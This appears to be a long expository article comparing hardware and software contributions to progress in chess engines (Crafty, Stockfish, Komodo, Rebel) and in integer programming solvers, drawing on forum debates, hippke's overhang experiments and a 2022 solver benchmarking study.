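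Hyatt had to adapt the old program to a newer way of communicating with the software that runs the games, and to fix a bug in how it read starting positions. He did not change its search or evaluation. In a trial position, both versions examined about 4 million nodes per second on one core, so the new version's advantage did not come from searching faster. The new version reached depth 19 in less than ten seconds, while the old one took about six seconds to reach depth 12. Hyatt warned that the two depths are not equivalent, because the new version prunes much more.

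The new version was first rated 2703 and the old one 2326, a lead of 377 points. The old version had played only 1,327 games by then. After each version had completed two runs of 30,000 games, the lead was about 360 points. The new version scored 66% against their common opponents, and the old one scored 22%.

To estimate the hardware factor, Hyatt compared the 20,000 nodes per second that Crafty 10.18 searched on a 90 MHz Pentium with the 30 million he expected on a six-core i7, a ratio of 1,500. Dailey, who had by now changed sides, used this ratio and the interim lead of 377 to argue that software had contributed more than hardware. His calculation in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more* assumes a gain of 60 Elo per doubling of speed. He noted that Crafty gained almost exactly 100 points from running on four processors instead of one. Four processors search a little over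 three times as fast, so this works out to about 60 points per doubling.

| | Elo gain | Doublings | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, Crafty alone | 377 | 6.3 | 78 |
| Software, with 300 added for Rybka | 677 | 11.3 | 2,500 |
| Hardware, Hyatt's estimate | | 10.6 | 1,500 |

If only Crafty's improvement is counted, hardware contributed more than software, by the equivalent of more than four doublings of computer speed. Dailey added 300 rating points to the software gain because Rybka 4, the best engine of 2010, was at least that much stronger than Crafty. With this addition, software contributed more than hardware.

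The addition is reasonable if the question is about chess engines in general and Crafty was about as good as any in 1995. Hyatt reported that two versions of Crafty had finished third and fourth in Jakarta. But he was unwilling to count Rybka's whole lead as progress in software, because Crafty might have a serious flaw and he could not run the same test on Rybka without its source code. He also thought the lead was closer to 200 points than 300 without the engines' libraries of prepared openings.

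Hyatt also replaced the assumed 60 points with a measurement. He gave Crafty 10.18 half its normal time, left its opponents at full time, and found that it lost 76 points. When he halved the time again, it lost another 88. In *Final results*, which he posted as Bob, he settled on 80 points per doubling. He also corrected the hardware factor for parallel overhead, since six cores give a speedup of about 4.5, and got a little over 1,000, or ten doublings. Ten doublings at 80 points each make 800 points for hardware, against 360 for software. He concluded that hardware had contributed two thirds of Crafty's progress and software one third.

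This is the best-documented result of the period, and people outside the forum read it too. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, had suspected that clever programming explained much of the progress, but changed his mind after reading Hyatt's post. However, Hyatt had measured only two of the ten doublings and extrapolated the other eight. He would have needed much weaker opponents to measure more, and he did not think the work worthwhile.

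The extrapolated total also looks too large. One reader asked how the Crafty of 1995 could have beaten grandmasters online if it was more than 1,100 points weaker than the Crafty of 2010. Hyatt answered that it had beaten them only in fast games, where computers have an advantage. He did not trust the 360-point or the 800-point figure, but he expected both to shrink and their ratio to stay about the same.

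The result depends as much on Hyatt's measurement as on Dailey's 300 points for Rybka. With the final figures, software gained 660 points if all of Rybka's lead is included, or 66 for each of the ten hardware doublings. Hardware gained 600 points at Dailey's value of 60 per doubling, slightly less than software, but 800 at Hyatt's value of 80.

#### Which computer represents 1995?

Dailey also objected to the choice of the 90 MHz Pentium. He pointed out that faster machines were on sale in 1995, including an Alpha workstation he had used himself. Since the i7 was close to the best available in 2010, comparing it with an ordinary 1995 PC exaggerated the progress of hardware. Hyatt had compared machines from the same manufacturer rather than machines of the same price or size, and Dailey thought no other choice would produce so large a difference.

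Hyatt answered that almost everyone in computer chess used an Intel PC in 1995 and still did in 2010. If rare and expensive machines were allowed, he could choose a Cray T932 supercomputer for 1995 and conclude that hardware had not improved. Both have a point, because Hyatt's factor describes what happened to the computers that chess players owned, while Dailey's would describe the progress of the best small computers.

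Dailey had a second reason to doubt the factor of 1,500. He had found that an old copy of Rebel, another 1990s engine, ran only about 100 times faster on new hardware than on old, using a single processor, while Crafty had gained a factor of 250 per core. Hyatt, replying as Bob in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, explained that Rebel had been compiled for the old processor, so it could not use the new one's 64-bit arithmetic or eight additional registers (small stores for the numbers a processor is working on). He had recompiled Crafty for the new machine, so it could use both.

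Dailey accepted that a recompiled Rebel would speed up by more than a factor of 100, but thought the factor would still be below 200. He estimated that Crafty's speedup, by contrast, was inflated by a factor of about 1.5 because the program was handicapped on the old machine. Crafty represents the board as sets of 64 bits, one for each square, and a 32-bit processor like the Pentium needs two operations to handle what a 64-bit processor does in one. Hyatt denied that Crafty was handicapped, saying that he had designed it to be fast on 32-bit computers and that it was as fast there as any program he had seen.

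If Dailey's estimate is right, Crafty's 250 becomes about 170, which is within his range for a recompiled Rebel. The two measurements therefore contradict each other less than the argument suggests. They also support Hyatt's remark that the division between hardware and software differs from program to program. For example, an engine that cannot use several cores gains much less from a modern computer than one that can.

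### A phone against a desktop, 2014

The third comparison came from a journalist, Silver (2014). In *Komodo 8*, he recounts hearing two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that engines had improved in ten years only because computers had become faster. He tested this by running Komodo 8, a new engine that Dailey had originally written, on an Android phone. Its opponent was Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop with a four-core i7.

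Silver compared the two machines by timing how long Komodo took on each to search 20 turns deep from the starting position. The phone took about 50 times as long. He reasoned that if Komodo's software were only 150 or 200 points better, Shredder's speed advantage would let it beat Komodo easily.

The engines played three openings, each twice with colors reversed, with 15 minutes per side plus ten seconds per move. Komodo won four games and drew two, for a score of 5–1. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 280 points.

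Komodo was probably the stronger side, but six games are too few to establish the margin precisely. If the engines had been equally strong, with a win, a draw and a loss equally likely in each game, Komodo would have scored five points or more about 4% of the time. Silver gives single-core ratings of 3232 for Komodo 8 and 2770 for Deep Shredder 10, a difference of 462. At 60 points per doubling, a fiftyfold handicap (5.6 doublings) would cut that lead to about 120 points, for an expected score of 4–2. Chance could easily explain the difference between that and the actual 5–1.

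Silver played so few games because he had to do much of the work by hand. The phone version of Komodo could analyze positions but not play against another engine, so he entered each of Shredder's moves, let Komodo analyze the position, and decided when it should move. This meant Komodo did not manage its own time. A reader suggested running both engines on one computer and giving Komodo a fiftieth of the time, which would have made manual play unnecessary.

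Other readers questioned the factor of 50. One wrote that phones were only eight to ten times slower than desktops in most tests. Another had measured a factor of 41 with a chess engine on his own devices. A more serious problem is that Silver timed Komodo, but Shredder was the engine that ran on the desktop. Readers doubted that an engine from 2006 could make full use of a processor from the 2010s. If it could not, its speed advantage was less than fiftyfold.

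ChessBase, which published the article, also sold Komodo. Silver was an editor there, and his conclusion recommends the engine and links to the company's shop. He published the moves of all six games, so readers can at least check the play.

A 50-fold speedup between 2006 and 2014 would require computers to double in speed every 17 months. In the argument over Crafty, Dailey had called a doubling every 18 months generous. If the factor of 50 holds for Shredder, the old engine lost despite getting at least as much extra speed as eight years of hardware progress would have given it.

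### How much must a doubling be worth for hardware to win?

The comparisons used different programs and periods, but one can put them on a common scale by dividing the Elo gain from software by the number of doublings in hardware speed. Hardware contributed more than software only if a doubling of speed adds more Elo than this break-even value.

| Programs | Software gain (Elo) | Hardware factor | Break-even value (Elo per doubling) |
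|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 5.32 to Rybka 3 | 535 | 200 (Hyatt) | 70 |
| Fritz 5.32 to Rybka 3 | 535 | 75 (Blass) | 86 |
| Crafty 10.18 to 23.4 | 360 | 1,024 | 36 |
| Crafty 10.18 to Rybka 4 | 660 | 1,024 | 66 |
| Deep Shredder 10 to Komodo 8 | 462 | 50 | 82 |

The participants mostly valued a doubling at between 50 and 80 points. At those values, hardware clearly contributed more than software only in the Crafty row. Software seems to have contributed more with Blass's hardware factor and in Silver's match, and the other two rows could go either way. In every row, the gain from software is large enough to refute the players Silver overheard. Even Hyatt, who argued hardest for hardware and thought that faster computers had made some of the new software possible, credited software with a third of Crafty's progress.

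All these comparisons share a weakness, however, because their estimates of software gains come from games played on modern computers. Hyatt suspected that the new Crafty's lead would be smaller if both versions ran on a 90 MHz Pentium. He never ran that test, and Silver's phone was far faster than a Pentium of that speed.

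## How strong is a modern chess engine at the speed of a 1990s computer?

At the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop computer of 1994, the engine Stockfish 8 plays about as well as Garry Kasparov did as world champion. This estimate comes from *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a researcher who posts as hippke. Stockfish is a free engine that has ranked among the strongest for more than a decade, and version 8 dates from 2016. The experiment approximates the test that Hyatt never ran, but it simulates old hardware instead of using it. Hippke ran Stockfish on a modern computer with less time to search, then worked out which old computer would have searched as many nodes.

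A "hardware overhang", as hippke uses the term, is a situation in which computers are already fast enough for a task but programs use them poorly. In chess, the overhang is the gap between how well an old computer played with the programs of its day and how well it could have played with modern ones.

### Slowing Stockfish down

The 2020 experiment consisted of 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of Stockfish 8 and a series of older engines. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the experiment and published each step.

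The starting point is Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on the CCRL list, for a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That allows 22.5 seconds a move, in which the Athlon searches about 17.5 million nodes. A computer ten times faster searches that many in a tenth of the time, so giving it 90 seconds for 40 moves reproduces the conditions of the rating list.

Next, hippke played Stockfish with 90 seconds against Stockfish with 45 seconds to measure how many rating points the engine lost when its time was halved. After twelve halvings, hippke had ratings for Stockfish from 17.5 million nodes a move down to about 4,000.

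| Nodes per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The losses grow as the engine slows, though not smoothly. Chance explains much of the unevenness, because hippke played only 100 games at the top step and raised the number to 1,000 in the lower half. Kasparov's rating of about 2850 falls between two rows of the table, at roughly 83,000 nodes a move.

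### Which computer had that speed?

In 2020, hippke converted speeds into MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, and a 100 MHz 486 runs at about 70. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips. If the estimate is right, a home computer with modern software could have beaten him three years earlier.

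The post also covers Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a large neural network. Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing for the same rating. Leela is therefore less suited to slow computers than Stockfish 8, and the oldest ones may be unable to run its network.

The 2021 version replaces MIPS with speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish, which better indicate how fast a chess engine runs. The last two columns of the table below combine those speeds with the ladder, the first at the rating list's 22.5 seconds a move and the second at three minutes a move, the usual pace of a classical tournament game.

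| Computer | Nodes per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds | Rating at 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 2550 | 3000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 2980 | 3205 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 3250 | over 3300 |
| AMD 5950X (2021) | 71,485,000 | over 3300 | over 3300 |

With the new data, hippke moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The measured speeds seem inconsistent with this change. The 1995 Pentium searches 83,000 nodes in 13 seconds, and even the 386 does so in 83 seconds. Stockfish would need a 1997 computer only if it had one to three seconds per move, but the Kasparov–Deep Blue match allowed about three minutes. The post warns that matching speeds to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, but the difference here is a factor of 60 or more. On these figures, 1994 is closer, and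 even that may be too late.

The date when contemporary engines caught up with Kasparov is uncertain too. According to hippke, they first reached his level on home computers around 2006, which makes the overhang about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. That date comes from the SSDF, the Swedish rating list. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that all the programs on the list ran on a 1200 MHz Athlon until some of them moved to a four-core computer in 2008. Good home computers of 2006 were considerably faster than that Athlon, so contemporary engines probably reached Kasparov's level earlier than the list shows.

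### What is a doubling of speed worth?

Hyatt had counted 80 Elo for each of ten doublings of speed. The ladder shows that the gain per doubling varies widely, and larger experiments with other engines confirm this. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos played thousands of games between copies of Houdini 3, one searching twice as many nodes as the other. The table compares his results with those for Stockfish 8 at about the same number of nodes.

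| Nodes per move before doubling | Gain, Houdini 3 | Draws, Houdini 3 | Gain, Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 | 16% | |
| 4,000 | 280 | 18% | 335 |
| 16,000 | 208 | 27% | 277 |
| 128,000 | 136 | 43% | 53 |
| 1 million | 93 | 57% | 35 |
| 2 million | 79 | 61% | 28 |
| 4 million | 78 | 64% | 20 |

The share of draws helps explain the decline. A slow engine makes many mistakes, and an opponent that searches twice as many nodes can exploit them. When both sides search millions of nodes, the weaker one rarely makes a mistake that loses the game.

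At the highest speeds tested, doubling the speed of Stockfish 8 gained only 14 points. With 100 games, chance typically shifts such a result by about 20 points, so the true gain could be zero or 50. There is stronger evidence that the gain shrinks as speed increases. In *Doubling of time control*, a tester called fastgm played 3,000 games for each doubling with another engine, Komodo 9.3. The first doubling, from ten seconds a game to twenty, gained 144 points, and the eighth gained 51.

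The gain from a doubling also varies between engines. At a million nodes a move, a doubling added 93 points to Houdini's rating but only 35 to Stockfish's. Laskos had fitted a formula to the Houdini data and used it to estimate the rating of a perfect engine. In a 2020 post on fastgm's results, he withdrew his general statements about the value of a doubling, because that value depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

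The rating gap between old and new software also varies with speed, shrinking in slower games. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on the same processor. Version 18, from January 2026, leads version 8 by 521 points in games with eight seconds a side plus a small increment, but by only 348 points with a minute a side.

John Kominek's tests of Stockfish at fixed numbers of nodes bear on Hyatt's suspicion that the new Crafty would have a smaller lead on an old Pentium. Kominek compared several versions with version 10 and reported, in a reply to De Billoëz (2026) in *Real engine ELO*, that the lead of versions 12 and later is largest between about 16,000 and 260,000 nodes a move. A 386 running at 1,000 nodes per second covers that range in 16 seconds to a little over four minutes, so these versions have their greatest advantage in rating points at the speed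 of an early home computer. At still lower speeds the lead shrinks, as Hyatt expected, because the newer program is too weak to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

Games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish 13 is 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish developers' tests, but only 379 points stronger on the CCRL list, where both play many other engines. If hippke's ladder has the same fault, slowing Stockfish down lowers its rating by less than the table shows, and the engine would be stronger on a 486 than hippke estimated.

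Kominek found that a ladder of this kind can produce badly wrong ratings. He let versions of Stockfish play one another at up to about 260,000 nodes a move. Above that, up to more than 500 million nodes, each version played only copies of itself. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000 points, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. Version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 in direct games at such speeds, so the older versions' higher ratings are an artefact. Kominek concluded that testers should play each version against others at every speed. The second version of hippke's experiment had no games between different engines below the starting point, although the first had used older engines for calibration.

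The comparison with Kasparov adds another uncertainty, because his rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against engines. The SSDF repeatedly lowered its whole list to keep it in line with human ratings, including by about 70 points in 1989 and 100 in 2000. According to Kominek, the games linking the two scales were never as good as one would have liked. The Stockfish developers warn in their FAQ that ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare.

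An error of this kind has a limited effect, because Stockfish's rating rises steeply with the number of nodes it searches around Kasparov's level. If engine ratings are 200 points too high, Stockfish would need 3050 points to equal him and would have to search about 336,000 nodes a move, four times as many as before. The 75 MHz Pentium can do that in less than a minute.

### Running an old engine on a modern computer

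In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, asked hippke the reverse question of how much computing an old engine would need to match a new one. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) uses Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s whose author had adapted it to the modern communication standard. Fritz was the obvious candidate, but its versions from before 2001 communicate only through their publisher's software.

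Rebel played 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish and lost them all. This result makes a gap of less than about 1,100 Elo points unlikely, but it sets no upper limit.

The published ratings are 2415 for Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium and 3544 for Stockfish 13, a difference of 1,129. From this, hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games. The standard formula gives one in about 333, or three in the whole match, and Rebel should have done better than that because the match computer was much faster than a Pentium. Either the two ratings are not on the same scale, or something in the test weakened Rebel's play. The adaptor connecting Rebel to the match software was so slow that hippke had to give Rebel an extra second of tolerance to stop it losing on time.

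One remedy is to slow the modern engine until the match is close, which hippke did in a separate comparison with the 1995 Fritz. Another is to choose engines closer in age. For this, hippke gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, more and more time against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35.

To measure hardware progress, hippke chose a good processor costing under $1,000 from each year. Using all cores, the 2013 processor runs Stockfish at 10 million nodes per second and the 2021 processor at 78 million, so the hardware factor is about 8. The software factor is 32, so the new program on the old computer has a fourfold advantage over the old program on the new computer.

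The 30–50% of chess progress that hippke attributed to computing is the hardware gain divided by the software gain alone. With eight times the computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points, which is 50% of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list and 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' tests. Both sources compare the versions on equal hardware, so the gaps contain only the software gain. The hardware share of all progress is the hardware gain divided by the sum of the two gains.

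| Unit | Software gain | Hardware gain | Hardware gain as a share of software gain | Hardware share of both gains together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, CCRL list | 379 | 189 | 50% | 33% |
| Elo, developers' tests | 631 | 189 | 30% | 23% |
| Doublings of computing | 5 | 3 | 60% | 38% |

In the last row, a factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 32 is five, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings. This row is probably the most reliable, because neither rating gap fits the games well. If three doublings gained 189 points, or 63 each, the remaining two of the five would have to gain 95 each to close the CCRL gap, or 221 each to close the other gap, but a doubling normally gains less as speed rises.

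All these games were played at 30 seconds or less, and hippke assumed that slower games would give a similar result. Later measurements suggest that the software factor depends on the level of play. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, Kominek compared Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, with a version from 2010. He estimated that the new version searching about 8,000 nodes a move plays as well as the old one searching 4 million, a factor of about 500, and that at a higher level of play, the new version matches the old one's 256 million nodes with a little under 32,000, a factor of more than 8,000.

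These factors are measured in nodes, and the new version takes longer to search each node. *The future of computer chess* (Zhukov, 2025) quotes a comparison in which Stockfish 17.1 searched only about 35% as many nodes per second as Stockfish 6, from 2015. If the 2010 version is about as fast as Stockfish 6, the factors in running time are closer to 170 and 2,700.

The nearest thing to a complete swap is Roman Zhukov's match between Stockfish and Fruit 2.1, an engine from 2005, described in *Stockfish 2020-04-29 (1 kn/s) vs Fruit 2.1 (2800+)*. Each engine ran on one core of the same modern processor. Fruit had 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds per move, and Stockfish had about a thousandth of that, 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move. The processor runs Stockfish at about 1.3 million nodes per second, so the handicap gave Stockfish roughly the speed of a 486. In the 2025 discussion,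 a programmer called syzygy wrote that Fruit "got crushed".

That match is stronger evidence for the contribution of software than the games between Stockfish 3 and 13, because the handicap was much larger. It also used the version of Stockfish from just before it adopted a neural network. But Stockfish still had the memory of a modern computer. In the discussion, the programmer Chris Whittington argued that much of the progress in software was possible only because of faster computers and larger memories.

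A modern engine does lose under an extreme handicap. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, Kaufman (2020) doubted a claim that Stockfish would play at 2400 if it looked only one move by one side ahead. Another participant tested this by playing Stockfish against Mephisto Gideon, a program from 1993, and Stockfish lost all eight games. Gideon searched about 15 million nodes a move on a modern computer, and Stockfish searched about 4,000. The result fits hippke's ladder, which puts Stockfish 8 at around 1900 with about 4,000 nodes a move. Restricting depth is also a harsher handicap than restricting time, since an engine on a slow computer can still follow a promising line many moves ahead.

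### Stockfish on real 486s and Pentiums

A few enthusiasts have run Stockfish on 1990s hardware. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2017), hammerklavier reported getting it to work after more than two years of attempts. Only version 6 would compile for processors older than the Pentium II. Another participant explained that later versions use a newer C++ standard, which old compilers do not support.

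| Computer | Memory | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 16 MB | about 1,000 |
| 486DX, 33 MHz | 48 MB | 500, rising to 1,000 |
| AMD 5x86 (a fast 486), 133 MHz | 48 MB | 1,400 to 2,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 64 MB | 6,200 to 7,400 |

The figures for the 486 are unreliable. Lejeune's captions for screenshots from the same tests give the 33 MHz machine about 2,000 nodes per second. *My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!* (Bicknell, 2023) quotes a later post by hammerklavier that gives only about 1,000 for a 75 MHz model with 12 MB. The speeds of the 386 and the Pentium match the two slowest in hippke's list. Those two entries are therefore probably speeds of Stockfish 6, although hippke presents them as results for Stockfish 8.

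At 1,000 to 2,000 nodes per second, a 486 would need about 40 to 80 seconds to search the 83,000 nodes that correspond to Kasparov's level. This supports hippke's first estimate for tournament play, but it is a calculation from speed. The posts report how fast Stockfish ran on these computers, but the ratings participants gave are guesses. A forum member called bnemias guessed 2600 to 2800 for Stockfish 6 on a 486. Lejeune estimated 2900 to 2950 for Stockfish 11 on the 75 MHz Pentium, close to the 2980 that hippke's ladder gives Stockfish 8 at 22.5 seconds a move.

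Memory may be a more serious obstacle than speed. Lejeune recalled that a typical 486 had 4 to 8 MB, far less than hammerklavier's machines. This probably matters little for the strength of classical engines, because hippke puts the effect of the memory that stores searched positions at only a few Elo points. But since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network, and in 2020 the network alone took up about 20 MB. Zenmastur, who managed computers in the 486 era, thought that an unusually well-equipped 486 could have held it.

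A slightly later computer can run the network without difficulty. *Provide vectorized NNUE code for SSE2 and MMX targets*, a 2020 change to Stockfish, raised the program's speed on a 1.13 GHz Pentium III from 38,951 to 80,586 nodes per second. The change uses instructions that old processors already had, so the earlier figure was below what the Pentium III could do. A participant in *Stockfish with new NNUE architecture and bigger net released* (2021) reported that the neural-network version is still much stronger than the classical one on a Pentium III. Leela's difficulties on slow hardware therefore do not extend to every neural-network engine. Stockfish's network is small and designed for ordinary processors.

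The engines of 2025 and 2026 have estimated ratings on 1990s computers, but no measured ones. The comparison that Zhukov quotes estimates that Stockfish 17.1 would search 350 nodes per second on a 386 and have a rating above 3000, ignoring the memory that its neural network needs. When the Stockfish team announced version 18 in January 2026, it called the engine stronger than any human "even when running on older or low-end hardware", but didn't name a computer.

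Stockfish 18 runs on a 1990s operating system. Naar published a build for the Pentium III in *Stockfish 18 for Windows 98*, following instructions that Fanael (2020) had worked out for an earlier version in *Current Stockfish on Windows 98?!*. Naar gave no speed or match results. Anyone with a working Pentium III could now play the newest Stockfish on it against Rebel or Fruit on a modern desktop, which would replace hippke's simulation with a test on real hardware.

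## How do integer programming codes from around 2001 perform on a modern computer?

On a modern computer, the best MIP solvers of about 2001 take roughly 50 times as long as those of 2020 on problems that both can solve. Even with a full day for each problem, the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in a 2017 benchmark, and the new solvers finish most of these in under ten minutes. These results come from *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), which compared both generations on one machine. The researchers also timed an old solver on a Pentium III to measure the hardware's contribution. They did not run a modern solver on the Pentium III, so the time-leap comparison for integer programming still has to be calculated from separate measurements.

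### Two generations on one machine

The old solvers are CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) and, for LP only, MOSEK 3.2 (2003). The new ones are CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020), Xpress 8.11 (2020) and, for LP only, MOSEK 8.1 (2017) and COPT 1.4 (2020). The computer has 64 GB of memory and an eight-core Intel i7 processor with a base speed of 3.6 GHz. Koch and colleagues ran each new solver on one core and on up to eight, and kept the better time. The old solvers can use only one core, except in one of their LP methods.

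Each generation of solvers is represented by a virtual best solver, which takes the time of the generation's fastest program on each instance, because the fastest program varies so much between instances. In an earlier comparison, the three leading solvers had about the same average time, but on individual instances the slowest could take 1,000 times as long as the fastest.

The MIP instances come from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. Most of the LPs come from benchmarks that Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University maintains. Koch and colleagues dropped instances that were too easy to time properly and MIPs that the new solvers could not solve in six hours, which left 60 LPs and 339 MIPs. Within 24 hours, the old solvers solved 56 of the LPs but only 105 of the MIPs.

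On the instances that both generations solved, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for LP and 50 times faster for MIP. These are geometric means, which keep a few very large speedups from dominating the average. The MIP figure corresponds to an improvement of about 22% a year. The old solvers were not clearly faster on any instance and matched the new ones on only one MIP. The slowest instance that the old solvers finished within the day took the new solvers less than three minutes.

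In LP, by contrast, a given method in a given solver often did not get faster, but the best choice of method and solver in 2020 beat the best choice in 2001. The old solvers can also handle almost every LP that the new ones can, given enough time and memory. The main obstacle is size. When an LP with 29 million variables appeared in 2008, no solver could handle it. CPLEX solved it in 2009 after 139 days, and more recent solvers needed 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores.

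Some of the study's choices favor the new solvers. Developers have tuned their programs heavily on MIPLIB instances, much as SAT developers have on old competition formulas, and Koch and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the progress. They also ran every solver with its default settings, which are probably better now than they were in 2001. Koch's coauthor Timo Berthold works for the company that makes Xpress. However, five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still too hard for every solver in the study.

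### How much faster did the computer become?

To measure the speedup from hardware alone, Koch and colleagues ran the same old program on the i7 and on an 870 MHz Pentium III, which was the old machine they could find. By 2001, Intel was selling faster chips, including a Pentium III at about 1 GHz and a Pentium 4 at 1.5 GHz, so the measured speedup somewhat overstates the progress of the best PCs.

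One of the two kinds of calculation tested was the barrier method of CPLEX 7, which approaches the best plan through the interior of the set of permitted plans. On 33 linear programs, the i7 was 21 times faster on average, with individual speedups between 16 and nearly 47.

The other test used 16 problems of finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. CPLEX solves these with a special form of the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of permitted plans. CPLEX 7 and CPLEX 12 take the same number of steps on each problem, so this part of the program has apparently not changed in twenty years. The two versions also run at the same speed on the i7, which suggests that newer compilers did little to speed it up. The i7 was again about 20 times faster than the Pentium.

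Clock speed accounts for only part of the speedup. The i7's base clock speed is 4.1 times the Pentium's, and its highest is 5.4 times. The rest comes from faster memory and a processor that does more work per clock cycle, and those gains vary with the calculation. Koch and colleagues give the individual times in the slides of a talk, which can be used to calculate the speedup for each problem. "Busy" in the table means that the other cores were running a program that constantly reads and writes memory.

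| Network problem | Pentium III | i7, idle | i7, busy | Hardware factor, idle | Hardware factor, busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| netlarge6 | 329 s | 8.5 s | 23 s | 39 | 14 |
| 16_n14 | 1,369 s | 48 s | 82 s | 29 | 17 |
| road_flow_07_TX_a | 4,370 s | 195 s | 630 s | 22 | 7 |
| square15 | 1,192 s | 73 s | 111 s | 16 | 11 |
| Average of all 16 | 1,146 s | 56 s | 121 s | 21 | 9.5 |

The lowest factor, 7, therefore occurs only on a busy machine, where the solver shares the path to memory; on an idle machine, the minimum is around 15. The highest values, above 45, come from the barrier test. Koch and colleagues do not identify the bottleneck in each case, but they note that the network method depends heavily on memory.

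"Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020" estimates that hardware became about 20 times faster over two decades, while software became about 9 times faster for linear programming (LP) and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming (MIP). Multiplying these factors gives a total speedup of about 180 for LP and 1,000 for MIP. With the MIP speedup, a problem that once took fifteen minutes would take less than a second.

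The factor of 20 is for a single core. The new solvers could use eight, and any speedup from the other seven counts towards the software factor of 50. Koch and colleagues describe that factor as purely algorithmic, which is too strong, because using eight cores requires a processor that has them as well as a redesigned solver.

### What the averages leave out

The factor of 50 applies to the 105 MIPs that the old solvers could finish. In the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, none of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 instances (62%) within 24 hours on the i7. (The paper also gives this number as 156, but only 149 matches its percentage.) The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these 149, finishing 123 of them in less than ten minutes and all but two within an hour. All three new MIP solvers finished 105 of the instances within six hours, and only twelve depended on a single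 solver.

Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives an 830-fold speedup, but Koch and colleagues call such a figure misleading because a different time limit or a penalty for unsolved instances could produce almost any number.

The old solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 instances. A computer twelve times as fast would therefore have let them solve only 14 more within a two-hour limit.

The new solvers solve these instances mainly by shrinking the search tree. One way is to add constraints, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. For the joiner in the first section, the LP solution was 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases. His time and plywood allow at most 4.5 pieces of furniture, so he can make at most 4 whole ones, and the solver can add that limit as a constraint. The LP then returns 4 desks and no bookcases, which is the best plan, and the tree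 shrinks from five nodes to one. Of the 339 MIPs in the study, the old solvers finished 2 without branching, and the new ones finished 25.

### Nine problems on both computers

Koch and colleagues timed nine MIPs with the old solvers on the Pentium III and with the new solvers on the i7, the starting point and present-day performance in the four-way comparison. The last column below shows each speedup divided by 20, the average hardware factor, to estimate the speedup from software.

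| Instance | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Old solver, Pentium III | New solver, i7 | Speedup | Speedup ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 131 | 24 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 | 1.7 |
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 s | 3.50 s | 57 | 2.9 |
| neos-1122047 | 64 | 1 | 79 s | 1.28 s | 62 | 3.1 |
| mod011 | 16,671 | 3,288 | 926 s | 5.77 s | 160 | 8 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 | 10 |
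| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 s | 1.49 s | 935 | 47 |
| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 s | 0.10 s | 2,680 | 134 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 s | 0.03 s | 13,700 | 685 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 | 2,186 |

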